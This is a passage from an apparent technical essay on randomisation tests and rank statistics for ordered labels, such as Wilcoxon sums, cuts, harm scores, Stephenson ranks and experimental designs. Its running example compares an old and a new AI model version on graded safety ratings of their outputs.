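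Fisher gave the same argument in physical terms. No experimenter can make the cups of tea identical in strength, temperature and amount of milk. Suppose these differences are already fixed and determine which four cups the woman will pick. If the experimenter then chooses at random which four cups get the milk first, the chance that she picks those four is still 1 in 70. Similarly, some prompts may be so harmless that any version would earn a D. The new version may receive all of them by chance, but we can count exactly how often that happens in the list of 70 assignments.

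The chance of a false rejection is usually somewhat below the limit. In the example, a developer with a limit of 0.05 rejects for 3 of the 70 assignments, or 4.3 per cent. Also rejecting at the next possible sum, 22.5, would raise this to 11 assignments, or 16 per cent. *Randomized Experiments with Ambiguous Record Linkage* (2026) notes that randomising at the boundary makes the rate exactly equal to the limit. Here the developer would reject a sum of 22.5 at random one time in sixteen, for a rate of exactly 5 per cent. Few developers would want a safety finding to depend on an extra random draw, so accepting 4.3 per cent seems more sensible.

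A small experiment also limits how low the p-value can be. With eight prompts, four for each version, the minimum is 1/70, or 0.014, so a developer who requires a p-value of 0.01 or less can never reject the sharp null, however good the new version is. With six prompts, three for each version, the minimum is 1/20, so only a perfect result could reach 0.05. Fisher recommended larger experiments for this reason. With 12 cups, the woman could make one mistake in each group and still have a p-value of 37/924, or 0.04.

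The guarantee requires the developer to choose the statistic without looking at which version received which labels. A developer who calculates five statistics and reports the one with the smallest p-value will reject too often. The developer can legitimately use all five by treating the smallest p-value as the statistic and recalculating it for every assignment on the list. The proof then applies again, because the developer repeats the selection for each assignment.

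Ding notes in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (2014) that Rubin viewed Fisher's test as a "stochastic proof by contradiction". An ordinary proof by contradiction refutes an assumption by deriving something impossible from it. Fisher's test is weaker because it derives only something improbable, which can still happen when the assumption is true.

### Shuffling instead of listing

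Listing every assignment soon becomes impossible. With 100 prompts, 50 for each version, there are more than 10^29 of them. Instead, a computer can keep the labels where they are, shuffle the assignment of prompts to versions thousands of times, and recalculate the statistic after each shuffle. If b of m shuffles give a statistic at least as extreme as the real one, the natural estimate of the p-value is b/m. But this is slightly too small. The correct formula is

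p = (b + 1) / (m + 1),

which counts the actual assignment as one of the draws.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the p-value should be 1/(m + 1), not zero, when none of the m shuffles matches the real result. Under the sharp null, the real assignment came from the same list as the shuffled ones, with the same probabilities. Ignoring ties, the real statistic is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 statistics, so it ranks first with probability 1/(m + 1).

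With 20 shuffles and a limit of 0.05, for example, a developer who uses b/m will reject if at most one shuffle matches the real result. The real result then ranks first or second out of 21, which happens 9.5 per cent of the time when the sharp null is true. With 1,000 shuffles the rate is 5.1 per cent, so the error hardly matters for a single test. It matters more when researchers run many tests and look for very small p-values. Phipson and Smyth give the example of a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has an effect, about 30 of them will have an estimated p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for the number of tests will remove them. A developer who tests an intervention separately on many types of prompt runs a similar risk.

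Adding one makes the p-value valid for any number of shuffles, and more shuffles make it more precise. If the full list of assignments would give a p-value near 0.05, an estimate from 10,000 shuffles will usually be within about 0.004 of it. When the computer can draw the same assignment twice, the formula gives p-values that are very slightly too large, but the excess is negligible with realistic numbers of prompts.

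Many people call this a permutation test because of the shuffling. Hemerik and Goeman reserve that name for tests in which researchers sample from two existing populations, such as Englishmen and Frenchmen, and the null hypothesis is that all the measurements come from the same distribution. The calculation may be identical, but a randomisation test is justified by the random assignment, whose probabilities the experimenter knows from having carried it out.

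### A distance between the two sets of labels

The proof holds for any statistic, including the distances between label shares that Volfovsky and colleagues recommend. One of these is total variation, the sum of the gaps between the two versions' shares of each label. (Many textbooks halve the sum, but this doesn't affect the test.) In the eight-output example, the gaps are 0.5 for A, 0 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.75 for D, so the distance is 1.5. Of the 70 assignments, 22 produce a distance of 1.5 or more, so the p-value is 0.31.

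This p-value is as valid as the 0.086 from the two-sided rank sum, although both come from the same eight labels. They differ because total variation does not depend on the order of the labels. For example, an assignment that gives the new version two As and two Ds is as extreme as the real one by this measure, but the developer would hardly regard it as equally good evidence of a safer model. Total variation is more useful for detecting a change with no clear direction, such as one that moves outputs from the middle of the scale to both ends.

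Volfovsky and colleagues applied this statistic to their survey data on men's education. The total-variation distance between men with a graduate parent and men without one was 0.804. They shuffled the men between the two groups 10,000 times, and the distances ranged from 0.174 to 0.413. Since no shuffle reached the observed distance, they report a p-value of 0. Phipson and Smyth's formula would give 1/10,001, or about 0.0001, which doesn't affect their conclusion that the two groups differ. But because these are survey data, the shuffles represent an assumed random assignment rather than one that took place.

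The choice of statistic can also change the p-value a lot in real experiments. *A First Course in Causal Inference* uses several statistics to test whether a job-training programme affected people's earnings. The one-sided p-value was 0.002 for the difference in average earnings, 0.006 for the rank sum, and 0.040 for the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative shares.

None of these statistics can detect certain changes. Lu, Ding and Dasgupta (2015), in *Construction of alternative hypotheses for randomization tests with ordinal outcomes*, describe a case with three labels in which the treatment changes every unit's label, yet each label is equally common with and without it. The sharp null is then false for every unit, but a comparison of the two versions' label shares will usually detect no effect, however many prompts the developer uses.

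### Testing for a rise of one label

With numerical outcomes, the same test also works for a hypothesis about the size of the effect, such as a constant gain for every unit. A one-step rise for every label would not work in the same way, because it treats the steps as equal and because a D, the top label, cannot rise. The developer could add that a D stays a D, but then an output rated D under the new version could have been either a C or a D under the old one. In the eight-output example, this leaves three of the eight missing labels undetermined, so the hypothesis is no longer sharp.

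Volfovsky and colleagues propose a more modest hypothesis. It picks out one label, say A, and supposes that the new version moves a stated share p of the units at that label up to B, while every other unit keeps its label. The experimenter then fills in the missing labels as follows:

- If an output from the old version has an A, its missing label is B with probability p, and otherwise A.
- If an output from the new version has a B, its missing label is A with probability q, and otherwise B.
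- All other missing labels are copies of the observed ones.

The probability q depends on how common the two labels are under the old version. If a share l_A of all units would receive an A from the old version and a share l_B would receive a B, then the units with a B under the new version consist of p × l_A that moved up and l_B that were there already. Therefore

q = p × l_A / (p × l_A + l_B).

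Suppose the developer wants to test whether the new version lifts half of the clearly unsafe outputs, so that p is 0.5. The old version's four labels in the example were A, A, B and C, so we can estimate l_A as 0.5 and l_B as 0.25. With these values, q is also 0.5. The missing labels for the old version's two As and the new version's B are now uncertain, so there are eight possible completed tables instead of one.

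This hypothesis is closer to what a safety team might want to know, but testing it has two drawbacks. First, the experimenter must account for l_A and l_B, which they can only estimate from the experiment. Four outputs, for example, are a very poor guide to how often the old version is clearly unsafe. Second, the test is no longer exact. The proof that limits false rejections relied on a single fixed list of statistics, but each completed table has its own list. Volfovsky and colleagues combine the lists from many randomly completed tables, which gives a reasonable p-value but no longer guarantees a limit on the false-rejection rate. A developer could restore the guarantee by using the largest p-value from any table that fits the hypothesis, but such a cautious test would miss many real effects.

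Volfovsky and colleagues tried their method on a simulated experiment with 500 units and three labels. The treatment moved 70 per cent of the units at the lowest label to the middle one, and two-thirds of those at the middle label to the top. For each pair of shares they tested, they built 1,000 completed tables and reshuffled each one 100 times. The shares that the test did not reject formed 95 per cent intervals of 0.63 to 0.83 for the lower move and 0.56 to 0.83 for the upper one. Both intervals contained the true share, which is encouraging, but a single simulated experiment can't show how often such intervals would miss the true share. They allowed for many possible values of the unknown label shares, which tends to make the intervals too wide. They warn that plugging in estimates of those label shares could make the intervals too narrow.

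## Rank statistics when there are only a few labels

The randomisation test is valid with any statistic, so the choice of statistic only affects which changes the test is likely to detect. The usual choice for ordered labels is the rank sum, which we used in the eight-output example. It uses only the order of the labels, and when most outputs are "fully acceptable", it gives very little weight to changes at the unsafe end.

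### Midranks and pairwise wins

The eight-output example used midranks, which give tied outputs the average of the ranks they occupy. In general, if L outputs have a lower label and t outputs share the label in question, those t outputs occupy ranks L + 1 to L + t, and

midrank = L + (t + 1)/2.

The rank sum, W, is the total of the new version's midranks. Frank Wilcoxon proposed the statistic in 1945. *On Integer partitions and the Wilcoxon rank-sum statistic* (Sills, 2024) reports that Wilcoxon already averaged tied ranks. In one example, the 12th and 13th smallest measurements were identical, so he gave both the rank 12.5.

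Two years later, Henry Mann and Donald Whitney arrived at an equivalent statistic, U, by comparing every output of the new version with every output of the old one. The new version gets one point for each win and half a point for each tie. (Mann and Whitney assumed measurements so fine that ties never occur, so the half points are a later addition.) In the eight-output example, the new version has the labels B, D, D, D and the old one A, A, B, C. The new version's B beats two As, ties with a B and loses to a C, for 2.5 points. Each D beats all four old outputs, for 4 points. U is therefore 14.5 out of a possible 16. Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the relative effect, which can also measure the size of the change.

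W and U carry the same information. An output's midrank equals 1, plus the number of outputs with a lower label, plus half the number of other outputs with the same label. Add this up over the new version's n outputs. The ones contribute n, and the comparisons with old outputs contribute U. Comparing the new outputs with each other contributes one point per pair, because either one of the two wins or each gets half a point, and there are n(n − 1)/2 such pairs. Therefore

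W = U + n + n(n − 1)/2 = U + n(n + 1)/2.

With n = 4, the last term is 10, and 14.5 + 10 gives the 24.5 found earlier. Since this term is the same for every assignment, W and U rank the possible assignments in the same order and give the same p-value.

An order-preserving recoding doesn't change U, W or the p-value. It gives one label a higher number than another exactly when the first label is higher, so every win, tie and loss stays the same, both in the actual assignment and in all the others on the list.

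However, U doesn't respond to every change. Suppose half of the old version's outputs are borderline unsafe and half borderline acceptable, while half of the new version's are clearly unsafe and half fully acceptable. A new output is rated higher than an old one half the time and lower half the time, so U stays close to its middle value however many outputs the developer collects. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, simulated a similar case with two groups of 1,000 measurements that had the same centre but very different spreads. Over 10,000 repetitions, the share of pairs in which one group's measurement was higher than the other's averaged 0.50.

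### The tie correction and the normal approximation

Statistical software often avoids shuffling by using a normal approximation. It subtracts the expected value of W, divides by the standard deviation that W would have under the sharp null, and looks the result up on a bell curve. If the versions have n and m outputs, and N is the total, the expected value is n(N + 1)/2. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

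Var(W) = [nm(N + 1)/12] × [1 − Σ(t³ − t)/(N³ − N)],

where the sum runs over the labels and t is the number of outputs with each label. (Sills gives an equivalent formula in terms of the squared midranks.) The first bracket is the variance without ties, and the second is the tie correction. In the eight-output example, the labels occur 2, 2, 1 and 3 times, so the sum is 6 + 6 + 0 + 24 = 36 and the correction reduces the variance from 12 to 11.1.

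The tie correction is much larger when one label dominates. The blog post *Assumptions and testing* discusses an experiment in which rats balanced on a rotating cylinder, some of them after receiving a muscle relaxant. Nineteen of the 24 recorded times were identical because the experimenters stopped the clock after five minutes. The p-value was about 0.085 without the correction and about 0.015 with it.

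Even with the right variance, the normal approximation can be poor. In the eight-output example, W is 1.95 standard deviations above its expected value, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.026. The exact p-value, from the full list of 70 assignments, was 0.043. Sills reports that two widely used programs, R and JMP, switch to the normal approximation whenever there are ties, even in small samples, where it is least reliable. A standard textbook recommends the exact test if there are "just a few ties" and the approximation if there are many, but gives no cutoff.

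An exact calculation doesn't require much work. In Sills's method, each output with midrank r contributes a factor (1 + zq^r), and the computer multiplies the factors together. For the eight outputs, the product is

(1 + zq^1.5)² (1 + zq^3.5)² (1 + zq^5) (1 + zq^7)³.

The terms in z⁴ correspond to the ways of choosing four outputs, and the power of q in each term is the rank sum. The expansion contains z⁴q^26 once and z⁴q^24.5 twice, which again gives 3/70. *Exact Inference for Contingency Tables With Ordered Categories* (Agresti, Mehta and Patel, 1990) gives an efficient algorithm for a wider class of small tables.

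A large experiment can have the same problem. Suppose each version produces 500 outputs, and 995 of the 1,000 are rated fully acceptable. The other five are rated clearly unsafe, and all five came from the old version. The normal approximation gives a two-sided p-value of 0.025, but the exact value is 0.062. W can take only six values here, one for each number of unsafe outputs the draw could have assigned to the new version, and a smooth curve fits six values badly. The approximation's accuracy depends on how many outputs fall outside the most common label. Shuffling the assignments avoids the problem and takes a computer a few seconds.

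### Midranks are scores too

Suppose 1,000 outputs, 500 from each version, receive these labels:

| Label | Outputs | Ranks they occupy | Midrank | Step to the next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clearly unsafe | 10 | 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 15 |
| borderline unsafe | 20 | 11 to 30 | 20.5 | 95 |
| borderline acceptable | 170 | 31 to 200 | 115.5 | 485 |
| fully acceptable | 800 | 201 to 1,000 | 600.5 | |

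The rank sum adds up these midranks, so a developer who scored the labels 5.5, 20.5, 115.5 and 600.5 and compared the means would get the same p-value. Moving from clearly unsafe to borderline unsafe changes the score by 15, while moving from borderline acceptable to fully acceptable changes it by 485. Few people scoring harm would choose to give the second move about 32 times as much weight as the first.

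The step between two neighbouring labels is half the number of outputs with either label. Here, the steps include (10 + 20)/2 = 15 and (170 + 800)/2 = 485. The weights therefore depend on how often raters use each label, not on what the label means. A recoding doesn't change the rank sum because the calculation uses these weights instead of the developer's numbers.

The choice of prompts also changes the weights. If the developer adds 9,000 harmless prompts on which every output is fully acceptable, the top step grows from 485 to 4,985 while the bottom step stays at 15. If hostile prompts made most outputs clearly unsafe, the bottom step could be the largest.

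Two possible experiments show what this means for rare, severe failures. Both produce the pooled counts in the table above.

| Label | Fewer severe failures: old | Fewer severe failures: new | Better ordinary answers: old | Better ordinary answers: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clearly unsafe | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| borderline unsafe | 5 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| borderline acceptable | 85 | 85 | 105 | 65 |
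| fully acceptable | 400 | 400 | 380 | 420 |

In the first experiment, the new version has no clearly unsafe outputs, but the rank sum is only 75 above its expected value, with a standard deviation of 3,174, so the two-sided p-value is 0.98. In the second, the new version is unsafe as often as the old one but has 40 more fully acceptable outputs, and the p-value is 0.002. A developer whose intervention was meant to prevent the worst outputs would want the smaller p-value in the first experiment.

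In the earlier example with 100 outputs from each version, the new version had the higher mean only if the first step was more than 1.25 times the second. With midranks from the pooled outputs, the first step is 25 and the second is 74, so the rank sum favours the old version. The difference is not statistically significant, with a two-sided p-value of 0.47.

An example in R Documentation's *malformations* shows that using midranks as scores can change the outcome of a test on real data. The data cover malformations in babies and their mothers' alcohol consumption, which is grouped into five ordered categories. Nearly all the mothers drank little or nothing, so the midranks of the two lowest categories are about 15,800 apart, while those of the two highest are 82.5 apart. The one-sided p-value is above 0.05 when the consumption categories are scored by their midranks, but below 0.05 when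 they are scored by the midpoints of their ranges.

*Marginal Homogeneity Model for Ordered Categories with Open Ends* calls midranks a very useful choice when categories differ greatly in size. Emerson and Moses (1985), in *A note on the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test for 2 X kappa ordered tables*, describe the rank sum as usually powerful against shifts. Midranks are reasonable for detecting a general shift when the researcher has no opinion about the distances between labels. But a safety team usually does have an opinion about them, and the label it cares about most is often the rarest.

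### Testing at a cut

The simplest alternative is to count the outputs on each side of a single cut between labels. A developer who is mainly worried about clearly unsafe outputs would count how many came from each version. Kimeldorf, Sampson and Whitaker (1992), in *Min and Max Scorings for Two-Sample Ordinal Data*, point out that this amounts to scoring the labels 0, 1, 1, 1, just as the rank sum amounts to scoring them by midrank. In the experiment with fewer severe failures, about 2 in 1,000 random draws would give all ten clearly unsafe outputs to the same version, so the p-value is 0.002.

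A test at the lowest cut ignores all movement among the three upper labels. It also needs enough clearly unsafe outputs. With only five in total, the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.062, even if all five come from the old version. With six, the minimum is 0.031. *Analyzing Data from Ordered Categories* objects to cuts in general because they waste information and because the choice of cut is subjective. The objection about subjectivity is much weaker if the developer specifies the cut before seeing the ratings and can explain why it matters.

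A developer who can't settle on one cut can use all three. For each cut, the developer takes the difference between the versions in the number of outputs that reach it, and divides it by its standard deviation over the random draw. The test statistic is the largest of the three results, ignoring signs. The developer recalculates all three after every shuffle and again keeps the largest, so the p-value accounts for selecting the largest result. In the experiment with fewer severe failures, the p-value is at most 0.005, compared with 0.002 for the lowest cut alone. This increase is small, and the test can also detect changes higher up the scale. The statistic is less sensitive to small gains spread over several cuts, because it uses only the largest result. That result may also favour the old version, so the developer should report all three with their signs.

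### Scores based on harm

The developer can also choose scores that express how bad each label is. If one clearly unsafe output is as bad as ten borderline unsafe ones, and outputs with the two upper labels do no harm, the harm scores are 10, 1, 0 and 0. With these scores, the p-value for the experiment with fewer severe failures is again about 0.002. Unlike the test at the lowest cut, this test can also detect a drop in borderline unsafe outputs. It ignores movement between the two upper labels because both score 0.

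Kimeldorf and colleagues check how much a result depends on the scores by calculating the smallest and largest values of the ordinary t-test statistic that any increasing set of scores can produce. One of their examples compares how courts in a New Mexico county dealt with 152 boys and 156 girls, with four outcomes ranging from release after counselling to referral to juvenile court. The statistic lies between −5.85 and −4.22, so the difference is convincing with any increasing scores. In a comparison of two ulcer treatments, it lies between 1.42 and 2.51. The usual limit is about 2, so the conclusion depends on the scores.

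When one version dominates the other, the least favourable scores always correspond to a single cut, so the developer can find the weakest result by checking only the cuts. Kimeldorf and colleagues warn against treating the largest value as if it came from an ordinary t-test, because nobody chose its scores in advance.

Some statisticians have proposed uneven scores for a different reason. In a small experiment, equally spaced scores give many assignments the same total. Slightly uneven scores separate these totals, which can make the test more powerful. Senn (2007), in *Drawbacks to noninteger scoring for ordered categorical data*, concluded that these tests are usually inferior to tests with whole-number scores despite the extra power. Scores based on harm are easier to defend because they mean something outside the test.

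### Stephenson ranks

Stephenson ranks put more weight on one end of the scale without requiring the developer to score each label. Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021), in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*, describe the usual version, which emphasises the highest outcomes. The experimenter chooses a group size s, and an output with rank r receives the score

C(r − 1, s − 1) if r is at least s, and 0 otherwise,

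where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This score is the number of groups of s outputs in which the output ranks highest, because the other s − 1 members must come from the r − 1 outputs below it. The sum of the new version's scores is therefore the number of groups whose highest-ranked member comes from the new version. Statisticians use these ranks to detect treatments that have a large effect on a few units.

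A safety test has to emphasize the lowest labels. Caughey and colleagues note that a researcher can reverse such a test by swapping the two arms and flipping the signs of the outcomes. Here, the developer ranks the outputs from best to worst, so that the clearly unsafe ones have the highest ranks, and adds up the old version's scores. The total is the number of groups of s outputs in which the worst one came from the old version. Outputs with the same label each receive the average of the scores for the ranks they occupy, not the score for their midrank.

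With s = 2, the test is the same as the rank sum. As s grows, the weight moves towards the unsafe end. For the 1,000 outputs above, the distance between the scores for "clearly unsafe" and "fully acceptable" divides into three steps as follows:

| Group size s | Clearly unsafe to borderline unsafe | Borderline unsafe to borderline acceptable | Borderline acceptable to fully acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
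| 2 | 2.5% | 16% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 13% | 49% | 38% |
| 30 | 35% | 56% | 9% |
| 100 | 77% | 23% | 0.4% |

The groups must be large because clearly unsafe outputs are rare. Only about 10 per cent of groups of 10 contain one, compared with 65 per cent of groups of 100. A suitable group size s therefore depends on how common the worst label is. The developer has to estimate this before the experiment, perhaps from earlier ratings of the old version.

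The two-sided p-values for the two experiments show how much depends on the statistic:

| Statistic | Fewer severe failures | Better ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank sum | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| Lowest cut | 0.002 | 1 |
| Largest difference over three cuts | at most 0.005 | at most 0.006 |
| Harm scores 10, 1, 0, 0 | 0.002 | 1 |
| Stephenson ranks, s = 10 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Stephenson ranks, s = 30 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
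| Stephenson ranks, s = 100 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The middle value, s = 30, detects neither change. It gives the most weight to the step between the two borderline labels, and in both experiments the two versions have the same number of outputs on each side of that step.

### Combining several rank statistics

A developer who doesn't know where on the scale the intervention will act can combine several statistics. Neuhäeuser (2009), in *A Maximum Test for the Analysis of Ordered Categorical Data*, proposed calculating a statistic for each of several competing sets of scores and using the largest as the test statistic. Kim, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*, apply the idea to Stephenson ranks with several values of s. They calculate a p-value for each statistic and take the smallest. The p-value they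 report is how often the random assignment alone would make the smallest p-value that low. They also describe a version that uses the largest standardised statistic instead, which gives nearly the same result in large experiments.

This calibration controls false rejections while losing less power than the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of statistics. Rank statistics calculated from the same labels tend to be extreme together, so the chance of a low minimum p-value is usually smaller than the Bonferroni bound.

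Kim and colleagues tried their method on an experiment in which 164 teachers took a course on electric circuits and 69 did not. They calculated a lower bound, at 90 per cent confidence, on the share of teachers who gained from the course. With a single statistic, the bound was 34 per cent for s = 2, 52 per cent for s = 6, 50 per cent for s = 10 and 21 per cent for s = 30. The combined method gave a bound of 50 per cent and did not require guessing the best value of s.

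The organisers had randomised the teachers separately at seven research sites, but that analysis did not take the sites into account. When Kim and colleagues did so, using a slightly different family of rank statistics, single statistics gave 23 to 28 per cent and two ways of combining them gave 31 and 34 per cent. In this case, accounting for the sites changed the answer more than combining the statistics did.

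They also ran simulations with 100 units, half of them treated, in which the treatment raised the average outcome by two points and made the outcomes either more or less spread out. The best value of s varied from case to case, and the combined method performed nearly as well as the best value in each. The outcomes in these simulations, like the teachers' test scores, were numbers with meaningful differences, and the method breaks ties at random because it counts the units that gained. A test of the sharp null on ordered labels requires neither meaningful differences nor random tie-breaking, so the developer can calculate each statistic with averaged ranks and shuffle as usual.

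For a safety intervention, the rank sum and the lowest cut make a good pair because each detects changes the other misses. In both experiments above, the smaller of their two p-values is about 0.002. The calibrated p-value is at most twice that, so it is below 0.005 in both. The developer has to choose the pair before seeing the results. Each added statistic makes the test a little less sensitive to changes the others already detect.

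### How many outputs a rank test needs

The power of a test is the chance that it rejects the null hypothesis when a particular change is real. Lu and colleagues used simulations to estimate the power of a test based on the squared difference between the numbers of wins and losses. This test is equivalent to a two-sided rank sum test when the two groups are the same size. They used experiments with 120, 160 and 240 units and four pairs of label shares. For each combination of experiment size and label shares, they constructed complete tables of potential labels, drew 200,000 random assignments from each table, and counted how often the p-value fell below 0.05.

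| Case | Shares without treatment, worst label first | Shares with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60%, 40% | 30%, 70% |
| 2 | 80%, 20% | 50%, 50% |
| 3 | 40%, 40%, 20% | 25%, 25%, 50% |
| 4 | 40%, 40%, 20% | 22.5%, 22.5%, 55% |

Power was higher in case 2 than in case 1, although the better label gained 30 percentage points in both. Power was also higher in case 4 than in case 3. In case 3, 120 units were not enough to guarantee 95 per cent power, but 160 were.

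Lu and colleagues also varied how closely each unit's two potential labels were related while keeping the label shares the same. The cases ranged from as few units as possible changing their label to the two labels being independent. Power was higher when the relationship was weaker. If the same prompts are easy for both versions, a random assignment that gives the new version the easy prompts raises its labels and also lowers the old version's. The gap between the versions then varies more from one assignment to the next, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The relationship mattered less in larger experiments, where power was close to 100 per cent. It still complicates planning, because no experiment can measure how closely the two potential labels are related.

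These sample sizes are far too small for most safety interventions. In all four cases, the treatment improves the label shares at every cut, and by at least 15 percentage points at one or more cuts. In the OpenAI study, the share of outputs with one of the two upper labels rose by only 3 points in the controlled pair. Detecting rare failures takes even more data. A two-sided test at the lowest cut needs about 4,700 outputs from each version to detect a fall in clearly unsafe outputs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 with 80 per cent power. Choosing prompts that provoke such failures more often would reduce that number, but the result would apply to those prompts and not to ordinary use.

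## What must be randomised, and how the test must follow it

The limit on false rejections holds because the list contains exactly the assignments the experiment could have produced, each with the probability it had in the experiment. The test therefore has to re-randomise what the experimenter randomised and leave everything else unchanged. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, accordingly reserve the term "randomisation test" for a test "based on randomization and nothing more than randomization".

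A trial at a Melbourne hospital illustrates the rule. Six wards stopped their weekend services, such as physiotherapy, one ward a month in random order, to test whether patients then stayed longer. The wards could be ordered in 720 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/720, or 0.0014. With a simple difference in average stay as the statistic, reshuffling the order gave a one-sided p-value of 0.083. Reshuffling the patients' wards or their months of admission gave p-values that rounded to zero. But the trial had not randomised which ward a patient entered or when, and patients in different wards might have differed in length of stay anyway because the wards had different specialities.

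Any restriction on the original random draw must also apply when the test reshuffles the data. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (Ham, Imai and Janson, 2022) re-analysed a survey in which 1,396 Americans chose between pairs of imaginary immigrants with randomly drawn attributes. The survey gave "escape persecution" as a reason for coming only to immigrants from Iraq, Sudan or Somalia. A reshuffle that gave this reason to an immigrant from Germany would create a profile that the survey could never have shown.

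A developer who compares two versions is likely to use one of four designs:

| Design | What the developer randomises | What the test reshuffles | Small example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version for each prompt | which prompts go to the new version | the prompts | 8 prompts, 4 for each version: 70 assignments |
| Both versions, separate raters | which of two raters reads which output | the two raters' labels within each prompt | 9 prompts with differing labels: 512 |
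| One version for each rater | which raters get the new version | whole raters | 10 raters, 5 for each version: 252 |
| Both outputs side by side | which version appears on the left | the positions within each prompt | 9 prompts with differing labels: 512 |

### One version for each prompt

The eight-output example used this design, with exactly four prompts for each version. If the developer tosses a coin for each prompt instead, two of the 256 possible assignments send every prompt to the same version and leave nothing to compare. *Randomized Experiments with Ambiguous Record Linkage* discards any assignment for which the statistic cannot be computed and draws again.

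The developer may also restrict the list to assignments that share some feature with the actual one. *Randomization-based Inference for Bernoulli-Trial Experiments and Implications for Observational Studies* (2017) proves that this kind of test is valid if the experimenter specifies the criterion in advance. For example, a developer who tossed coins and got four prompts for each version could limit the list to the 70 assignments with that split.

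If some prompts are much riskier than others, it helps to randomise within blocks of similar prompts. Suppose the eight prompts were four hostile ones and four harmless ones, and the developer drew two from each block for the new version. The eight labels are the same as before, with A for "clearly unsafe" and D for "fully acceptable":

| Block | New version | Old version |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile prompts | B, D | A, A |
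| Harmless prompts | D, D | B, C |

There are six ways to choose two prompts from each block, so the list has 6 × 6 = 36 assignments. The new version has the two best labels in each block, which happens in one of the 36, so the one-sided p-value is 0.028, compared with 0.043 without blocks. Blocking helps because it prevents the draw from giving the new version most of the harmless prompts. It also raises the smallest possible p-value from 1/70 to 1/36, but this drawback soon disappears as the number of prompts grows.

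With blocks, the developer ranks the outputs within each block, so that no label on a hostile prompt is compared with one on a harmless prompt, and then combines the rank sums. Kim and colleagues describe two ways of weighting the blocks that the statistician van Elteren proposed in 1960. The first divides each block's rank sum by one more than the number of outputs in the block. In large experiments, this is the most powerful choice against certain kinds of small effect. The second divides each rank sum by the number of ways to pair a new output with an old one in the block. Apart from a constant, this adds up the blocks' relative effects, so every block has the same influence.

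The two weightings are equivalent when the blocks have the same size and the same split between versions, but they can differ a lot otherwise. With 20 hostile and 180 harmless prompts, each split evenly between versions, the first weighting gives the harmless block about nine times as much influence as the hostile one, so a safety team would often prefer the second.

Stephenson ranks need care when blocks differ in size. Kim and colleagues point out that with groups of five, the top output scores 3,876 in a block of 20 but 126 in a block of 10, and any block with fewer than five outputs contributes nothing. They suggest dividing the ranks by the block size plus one before transforming them.

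### Both versions, with separate raters

In this design, both versions answer every prompt. The developer draws two raters for each prompt and tosses a coin to decide which of them reads the new version's output. The unit is a rating task, meaning one rater's judgement on one prompt. Under the sharp null, each rater would have given the same label to the other output, so if the coin had landed the other way, the two labels would have been swapped between the versions.

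The simplest statistic is the number of prompts on which the new version received the better label, and the test that uses it is the sign test. Suppose the label rises on eight prompts, falls on one and ties on the rest. Swapping tied labels changes nothing, so only the other nine prompts matter. Their coins could have landed in 2^9, or 512, ways. Nine of these give eight rises and one gives nine, so the one-sided p-value is 10/512, or about 0.02. The two-sided p-value is 20/512, or about 0.04.

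One rater may be much stricter than the other, but a coin toss determines which version the strict rater labels. The same people can rate outputs for many prompts, provided the developer tosses a separate coin for each prompt and one output does not affect the label of the next.

The sign test uses only the order of the labels, because it records which of two labels is better and not by how much. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is different. As Jiang, He and colleagues (2017), in *Wilcoxon Rank-Based Tests for Clustered Data with R Package clusrank*, set out, it ranks the absolute sizes of the differences within pairs and then restores their signs. To rank a rise from A to B against a fall from D to C, the developer has to know which step is larger. Suppose all eight rises are from A to B and the one fall is from D to C:

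| Scores for A, B, C, D | Sign test, one-sided p | Signed-rank test, one-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0, 2, 2.5, 3 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| 0, 1, 2, 100 | 0.020 | 0.074 |

The signed-rank test's p-value can fall above or below 0.05 depending on which scores the developer picks for the labels. The test is valid if the developer picks the scores in advance, but it relies on more than the order of the labels, although textbooks often present it as the natural counterpart of the rank-sum test.

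The sign test ignores how many prompts tie, so its p-value is the same whether there are 10 ties or 1,000. It also gives a rise of one label as much weight as a rise of three. A developer who is mainly concerned about clearly unsafe outputs can apply the sign test to only the prompts on which exactly one of the two outputs is rated clearly unsafe. When the labels are reduced to two categories like this, the sign test is called McNemar's test.

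### One version for each rater

Sometimes the developer wants each rater to see only one version, so that nobody can compare the two. The unit of randomisation is then the rater, together with everything that rater labels. Ten raters can be split five and five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004, however many outputs each rater labels. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) counts possible assignments the same way for any experiment that assigns treatment to whole groups, as the number of ways to choose the treated groups, including the actual choice.

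Collecting more outputs per rater makes each rater's overall result less erratic, but does not change the chance that random assignment puts the strictest raters in the same group. Six raters can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so a one-sided test can just reach 0.05 and a two-sided test cannot. Four raters can be split into two pairs in only six ways, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/6. *Exact P-values for Network Interference* (2015) notes that assigning whole groups typically reduces power because it rules out many assignments.

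Jiang and colleagues describe a rank sum test for this design. The developer ranks all the labels together, adds up each rater's midranks, and reshuffles the raters' totals between the versions. If raters label very different numbers of outputs, the totals give more weight to those who label more. Using each rater's average midrank instead gives all raters equal weight.

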